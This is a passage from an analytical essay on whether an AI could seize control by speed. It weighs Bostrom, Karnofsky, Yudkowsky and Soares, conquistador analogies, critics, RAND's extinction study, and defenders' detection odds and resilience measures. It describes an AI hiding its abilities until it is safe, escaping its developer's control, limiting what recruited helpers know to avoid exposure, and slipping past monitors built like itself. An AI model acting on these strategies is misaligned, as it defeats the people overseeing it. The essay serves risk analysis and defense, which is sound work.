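5. People cannot reverse the result.

If all five are true, F is smaller than R, and the defenders' response comes too late. Most attackers can choose the time and place, so few people dispute that premise. The claim about hidden preparation probably matters most, because defenders who notice the preparations six months ahead have six months to respond, even if the open phase lasts only an hour.

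### The case for a takeover by speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He used the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, such a mind could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Bostrom thought one project might gain a decisive strategic advantage if its AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days, because competitors would have no time to catch up.

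In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI at first hides its abilities and behaves well because people could still switch it off. It acts openly only when it no longer needs secrecy. By then its preparation has largely decided the outcome, which is what the Marine Corps hopes for in a campaign.

Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, bases his argument on the number of AIs instead of superior intelligence. He estimated that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could afterwards run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. Working around the clock, 300 million copies would put in as many hours as about 1.3 billion people working 40-hour weeks. Karnofsky thinks such a population could earn money, do research, recruit people and set up computers at a site it could defend. With human-like skills and numbers close to humanity's, he writes, "we've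 got a civilization-level problem." But the copies would start out on someone else's machines, and the owner could notice what they were doing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people can be confident of losing to a much smarter opponent without knowing how they will lose. A beginner who plays a strong chess program can't predict its moves but can predict the result. In their illustrative story, though, the takeover is gradual, because the AI, called Sable, needs people to run the power stations and factories until it has robots. Sable gets out of its company's control, works through people who mostly don't know whom they are working for, and uses an engineered plague to make society depend on it.

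Bostrom's scenario depends more on speed than Karnofsky's. It is much weaker if AI improves slowly enough for rivals to keep up, whereas the large population of AIs in Karnofsky's scenario could also win a long contest.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gave a short talk called *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. He looked for historical precedents to answer people who thought an AI could take over only if it became stronger than the rest of the world combined. Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztec empire and Francisco Pizarro the Inca empire, each with a few hundred Spaniards at the start. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. All three campaigns took place within about thirty years.

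In Kokotajlo's account, none of them had godlike technology. Their guns took two minutes to reload, so they mostly fought with swords, and many Spaniards swapped their metal armor for Aztec cloth armor because it was more comfortable and almost as good. He describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which a newcomer wins a battle, gains allies and uses them in the next battle. He argues that an AI could do the same with somewhat better weapons and advice, without having to fight everyone at once.

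| | Cortés in Mexico | Pizarro in Peru | Afonso in the Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own soldiers | About 500 at the landing | 168 when he seized the emperor | Usually about 1,000 |
| Time | Landed in 1519, took the capital in 1521 | Seized the emperor in 1532, took Cuzco, the capital, in 1533 | 1506 to 1513 |
| Local allies | About 98 percent of his army | Many peoples under Inca rule | Troops for battles and garrisons |
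| What went wrong | The Aztecs drove him out in 1520 | A rebellion besieged Cuzco in 1536 | He failed to take Aden in 1513 |

The allies are most relevant to the argument about speed. If 98 percent of Cortés's army was native, he had 49 allies for every Spaniard, and they had their own reasons to join. The city of Tlaxcala, for example, had been fighting the Aztecs for generations. When the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of the Aztec capital, Cortés survived because Tlaxcala took him in. A newcomer without such allies would probably have died.

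Gardiner's *The Aztec Empire*, an article in a student history journal, treats the conquest as a case of subjects defecting from a dominant power. Gardiner also warns that the Spanish accounts were self-serving. Soldiers who wanted rewards from the king had reason to describe victories by a handful of Spaniards, which partly explains the famous ratio of troops.

A common objection is that disease had weakened the defenders. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in the autumn of 1520, after the Aztecs had expelled Cortés and before he returned, and it killed the emperor who had led the resistance. In Peru an epidemic probably killed the ruling emperor and his heir, and his other sons then fought a civil war that had barely ended when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo answers that Afonso won without help from disease. In *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*, which he wrote before reading further,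 he expected to find that disease mattered in Peru because it shrank armies and led to the civil war. He reasons that even an epidemic that killed nine people in ten would have left the defenders far more numerous than the attackers. But a state that has lost most of its officials may lose more than nine-tenths of its ability to act together, and Boyd would have said much the same.

The cases also include few failures. When asked about failed expeditions, Kokotajlo said that perhaps six to twelve others wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and that this nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too. The expeditions had only two large empires to attack, so the comparison group is very small.

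The conquests are weak evidence that attackers win through speed. Cortés took more than two years to defeat the Aztecs, who had time to negotiate with him and beat him once. The Aztecs and Incas lost because they misjudged the newcomers and because many of their subjects preferred a change of ruler. Pizarro did seize the emperor Atahualpa in a single afternoon, but the last Inca stronghold held out until 1572. One reader of Kokotajlo's talk pointed out that the last native rebellion against European control in Mexico ended in 1933, and that the Spanish at first had to govern through local elites.

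The analogy supports the claim that a small force can take over a large region, but it is more informative about diplomacy than about speed. Kokotajlo thinks a real AI takeover would mostly not be military. But an AI that works by winning people over has to reveal something to get their consent. Suppose it recruits 50 helpers who know enough to expose it, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of going to the police. The chance that at least one does is 64 percent. The AI could lower that figure by telling its helpers less, or by working for a human faction whose members believe they are in charge.

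### What the critics dispute

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people confuse intelligence with power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that modern humans are far more powerful than their ancestors, with almost the same brains, because they have better tools, including AI. They accept that humans' slowness is a real limitation, but think it matters in only a few real tasks, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, where people automate the fast part and keep control of the whole.

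That answers the claim about fast thinking better than the claim about hidden preparation. It doesn't cover war, because Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis. In a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they also accept that new technology spreads slowly through the economy because firms must buy it, train staff and satisfy regulators, while an attacker can skip all of that. A hospital may need a year to start using an AI tool that a criminal could use the day it came out.

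The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the original argument more broadly. The project doesn't expect advanced AI to spread slowly, and it rejects the view that people can adequately control AI systems without making sure the systems share human aims.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. But an AI attacker might not need to do that. The Tlaxcalans thought they were acting in their own interests when they sided with the conquistadors. Similarly, an AI could offer to help a general carry out a coup he already wanted, which would not take superhuman persuasion.

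The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, object that an AI with long-term plans would face people who have powerful AI engineers, hackers and analysts of their own. They also argue that intelligence gives less advantage as plans get longer. A good weather model beats a simple one for tomorrow's forecast, but neither can predict whether it will rain on a given day next spring. They cite Swedish army intelligence tests, in which the heads of large firms averaged about 6.7 and doctors about 7.4. They suggest that firms would choose cleverer leaders if raw intelligence decided long contests.

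The Swedish comparison is weak evidence about a mind far outside the human range, because everyone in it is human. A reader also fairly pointed out in a comment under the essay that an AI needs only one long plan that works, while the argument is about plans in general. Barak and Edelman wrote when training AI by trial and error had achieved little outside games, and a model has since completed the 32-step simulated attack, though in a static network. Their argument is strongest for plans that depend on how millions of people will behave a year from now, as holding power after a takeover probably does, and much weaker for a short, well-rehearsed strike.

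RAND's 2025 study of extinction risk asked how an AI could kill everyone, a narrower question than how it could take control. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team tried to disprove its own hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to wipe them out. The team concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. The team could not rule out extinction from engineered pandemics or the deliberate release of extremely strong greenhouse gases, though it thought both would be immensely hard to carry out.

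Vermeer lists four things the AI would need: the goal of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to get human help and stay hidden long enough, and the ability to keep operating without people. The team concluded that the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any one of them. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. Three of the four have little to do with speed of thought, and the need to stay hidden long enough restates the claim about unseen preparation.

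The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns about such dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that conquerors seldom need to kill many people. German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, about 0.01 percent of the country's nine million people, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that had control could take as long as it liked to do anything else.

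This is a good reason not to treat extinction as the test, but the Rotterdam ratio is misleading because a German army was already winning the ground war when the bombing came, at the end of five days of fighting. The Dutch government also went to London and fought on, and the Allies freed the country in 1945. A takeover of the whole world would leave no refuge like London, so the claim that people couldn't reverse it is more plausible, but the attacker would have to win everywhere. Acharya, Krueger and colleagues (2023), whose coauthors include the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, likewise list an irreversible loss of control among the risks of advanced AI, and add that experts don't agree on how such risks would arise.

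### Which steps depend on thought

An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people is a thousand times faster only at steps that consist of thinking. The steps of attack and defense can be sorted by what limits their speed.

| What sets the pace | Attacker's steps | Defender's steps |
|---|---|---|
| Thought and computing | Find software flaws, plan, write messages | Sort alarms, find the same flaws, trace the intruder |
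| Factories and transport | Build robots, chips and power plants | Replace damaged equipment, deliver supplies |
| Human consent | Recruit helpers, win over officials | Approve a shutdown, pass a law, install a patch |
| Biology | Grow and test organisms | Test and produce a vaccine |

Some steps fall between the rows of the table. Copying software takes minutes, but the copies need spare computers, and either someone has to pay for those computers or their owners have to miss the copies running on them.

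An attacker can choose a plan that consists mostly of thinking, while the defender may need other people's approval to respond. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* describes this happening in 2026. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, AI models found many more software flaws, and found them much faster, but organizations didn't speed up their fixes to match. An AI may take an hour to find a flaw in a hospital scanner's software, but to install the fix, the hospital needs the manufacturer's approval and an evening when it can spare the scanner.

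The balance changes if the attacker wants to keep what it takes. Computers need electricity, and power stations need spare parts and people who know how to fit them. An AI that shut down a country's factories would have a problem with its own supplies within days. This is why both Vermeer and the Sable story give so much weight to an AI being able to keep going without people.

Biology may slow an attacker less than people hope. Skeptics often point out that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill gained by doing. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) doubt that this is a reliable obstacle. One of their cases is a Norwegian extremist who, working alone, carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. Even a skilled attacker would still have to wait for cells and animals to grow.

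Suppose a plan takes 180 days, with 120 spent thinking and 60 spent waiting for deliveries, builders and other people's decisions. An attacker that thinks a hundred times as fast needs about 61 days, and one that thinks a million times as fast still needs 60. During those 60 days, other people are involved and might notice something.

### How long preparations can stay hidden

Suppose defenders have a 1 percent chance each day of discovering the preparations, independent of the other days. The chance that 180 days of preparation stay hidden is 0.99^180, or about 16 percent. For 90 days it is about 40 percent. The attacker in the previous example, who cut its plan to 61 days, would have about a 54 percent chance of staying hidden.

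| Daily chance of discovery | Hidden for 90 days | Hidden for 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% (skilled concealment) | 80% | 64% |
| 1% | 40% | 16% |
| 3% (AI defenders searching) | 6% | 0.4% |

Real intrusions suggest that a 1 percent daily chance of detection is not too low. The BRICKSTORM break-ins lasted 393 days on average, which corresponds to a constant daily chance of about 0.25 percent. The espionage cases, with a median of 122 days, correspond to a little under 0.6 percent. Both figures leave out intruders who were never found. However, an attacker who is buying computers, hiring helpers and preparing to run a country gives people more reasons to notice than a spy who copies emails.

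More copies don't necessarily help either. If the risk comes from the work, because every purchase or break-in might alert somebody, ten teams working for 18 days have the same 16 percent chance of staying hidden as one team working for 180 days. If the risk depends on how much time passes, for example because an auditor might visit on any day, the ten teams have an 83 percent chance. An attacker would therefore gain most by speeding up work that leaves no traces, such as planning on its own machines.

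The true daily chance of discovery is also poorly known, which a fixed 1 percent ignores. Suppose there is an even chance that the defenders can't see the preparations at all or that they discover them at 2 percent a day. The average is still 1 percent, but the attacker has a 51 percent chance of staying hidden for 180 days. After 90 days without an alarm, the chance that the defenders can't see the preparations has risen from 50 to 86 percent. Months without an alarm might mean that nothing is happening or that the alarms don't work. Defenders can find out whether the alarms work by hiring people to stage a mock plot.

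Defenders also need to make the discovery early enough to respond. If an effective response takes 30 days to prepare, they must make the discovery by day 150, and the attacker's chance rises from 16 to 22 percent. If it takes 90 days, the chance rises to 40 percent. In this example, cutting the response time from 90 days to 30 helps the defenders about as much as raising the daily chance of discovery from 1 to 1.7 percent.

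AI defenders could raise the daily chance of detection considerably, since they can read every log and every invoice. Barak and Edelman want people to use AI systems with short, narrow tasks for this monitoring. But if the monitoring systems come from the same company as the attacker, or were trained on the same data, they may overlook the same things, and a thousand copies of one system might catch little more than a single copy would.

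### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and when bad actors can do it. The buffer exists because the first model with a new ability is expensive and closely held. The cost of matching that model then falls quickly. Toner writes that a task that needed one of the world's best computing clusters may run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. She therefore thinks trying to keep such abilities out of reach forever would be invasive and would fail.

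Defenders get a longer buffer if companies delay the release of freely downloadable models or testers spot a dangerous ability sooner. Suppose testers foresee six months ahead that a model will be able to break into water utilities, and a freely downloadable equivalent comes out seven months after the model. The utilities then have 13 months. If they need 24 months to repair their systems, the work will be about half finished by then.

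Estimates made in 2026 suggest that buffers are getting short. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and public ones at a few months at most. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of five English-speaking countries as an admission that nobody can keep these abilities away from criminals any longer. R&D World quotes a manager at the security company Palo Alto Networks who gave organizations three to five months to get ahead of attackers, though his company sells the security products they would buy to do so.

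A commentary in Lawfare argues that time alone isn't enough, comparing buffers to pandemic lockdowns, which helped only if a government used them to prepare a way out. In this comparison, the vaccine is AI tools for patching software and listing an organization's equipment, and somebody has to get those tools to small organizations with no security staff. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* asks Congress to fund such work in small businesses, local utilities and open-source software projects. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) calls this capacity to adapt "resilience" and urges governments to work on it alongside changes to the models themselves.

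Toner says her argument covers people who misuse AI, not an AI that acts for itself. For the water utilities, seven of the 13 months come from the time criminals need to get a comparable model. If the attacker is the new model itself, those seven months disappear and only the six months of foresight remain. Secret training or an unexpected jump in ability could remove those too. Toner writes that she feels much less hopeful about adaptation in that case, and also if several new threats arrive within a few years.

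### Preparing so as not to need speed

A defender who can't keep up with a fast attacker may be able to prepare so that a few days' delay does little harm. Much of what follows is ordinary emergency planning that would also help against human attackers, storms and accidents.

Defense in depth works on a network as it does on a battlefield, provided that the barriers don't share the same weaknesses. If an intruder must pass ten independent barriers, each with a 20 percent chance of stopping it, it gets through all ten about 11 percent of the time. If all ten run the same software, so that a flaw that opens one opens them all, it gets through 80 percent of the time. Organizations that buy all ten products from one supplier presumably do so because it is easier.

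Reserves matter most for the slow steps in the table. A large power transformer can take more than a year to build, so a country that must order new ones after an attack could have an R of more than a year, however cleverly it responds. If it keeps spares in a warehouse, R falls to the weeks needed to move and install them. Toner's suggestions for pandemics include stockpiling protective equipment and building the capacity to scale up vaccine production quickly.

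Defenders can set up spare systems in advance so that an attacker's speed matters less. A water company whose crews can open valves by hand might still supply its customers after losing its control computers for two weeks. An attacker that counted on a water shortage to force a surrender would then fail, however fast it was. But crews lose this skill without practice, and a manager who has gone ten years without an attack will see cutting practice days as an obvious way to save money.

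Waiting for approval is the slowest part of many responses, and defenders can avoid it if they are authorized in advance. Electricity grid operators already have this authority. When demand threatens to bring down the whole grid, their equipment automatically cuts off some districts. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes something similar on a much larger scale, an "off switch" that would let governments monitor, restrict and if necessary halt dangerous AI work worldwide. States would have to agree on the switch and build it beforehand. It would not stop a copy of the attacking AI on a stolen or hidden computer that the switch could not reach.

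Defenders can use AI to speed up the steps that require thinking, such as sorting alarms. They also start with far more computers than an escaped AI would have. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend letting simpler, more reliable systems supervise more capable ones, and installing circuit breakers, which automatically stop a process when it crosses a safety limit. Barak and Edelman hope that AI will help people write software they can prove free of certain flaws, which would remove openings before attackers could exploit them. Replacing the old software would take years, so defenders would have to do it before an emergency.

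### When the response does the damage

An automatic response brings R close to zero, but a larger response makes a false alarm more costly. Suppose 1 alarm in 100 is real, and responding to a real one immediately, instead of after an hour's check, prevents $500 million in damage. Responding immediately then saves an average of $5 million per alarm. If the response pauses one data center and costs $1 million per false alarm, it saves about five times as much as it costs. If it shuts down a whole country's data centers and costs $50 million per false alarm, it costs almost ten times as much as it saves.

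These figures don't account for how an attacker would react. If a certain pattern of traffic makes a hospital disconnect itself, anyone who can imitate the pattern can shut the hospital down. Repeated false alarms may also lead staff to switch off the automatic response, and the attacker can then strike. Whaley similarly found that defenders were easier to surprise after a false alert.

A mistake could be worse between states. Toner discusses a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want states to deter one another from racing for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. Under this policy, a false alarm might lead one country to attack another's data centers. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that states are more likely to miscalculate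 if they spend a long time not knowing how capable each other's AI is, so faster development could make their relations more stable. But in the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that haste is already leading developers to cut corners.

Kapoor and Narayanan worry about emergency powers that outlast the emergency. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft of a U.S. Senate bill would have made it a crime to put any description of bomb-making online. The government also tried for years to restrict encryption, which later became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to build resilience, but they concede that American governments have invested little in it so far, because it needs many agencies to cooperate, while a president can restrict an AI company alone. A defender that neglects resilience may therefore end up relying on hasty restrictions.

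A less disruptive compromise is to automate only responses that people can undo. An alarm might pause one system for an hour, and the system would then restart unless a named person extended the pause. This would give people an hour to investigate and limit the interruption from a false alarm to an hour. An attacker that knew the rule could time its attack for when the named person was asleep, so there should probably be two of them, in different time zones.
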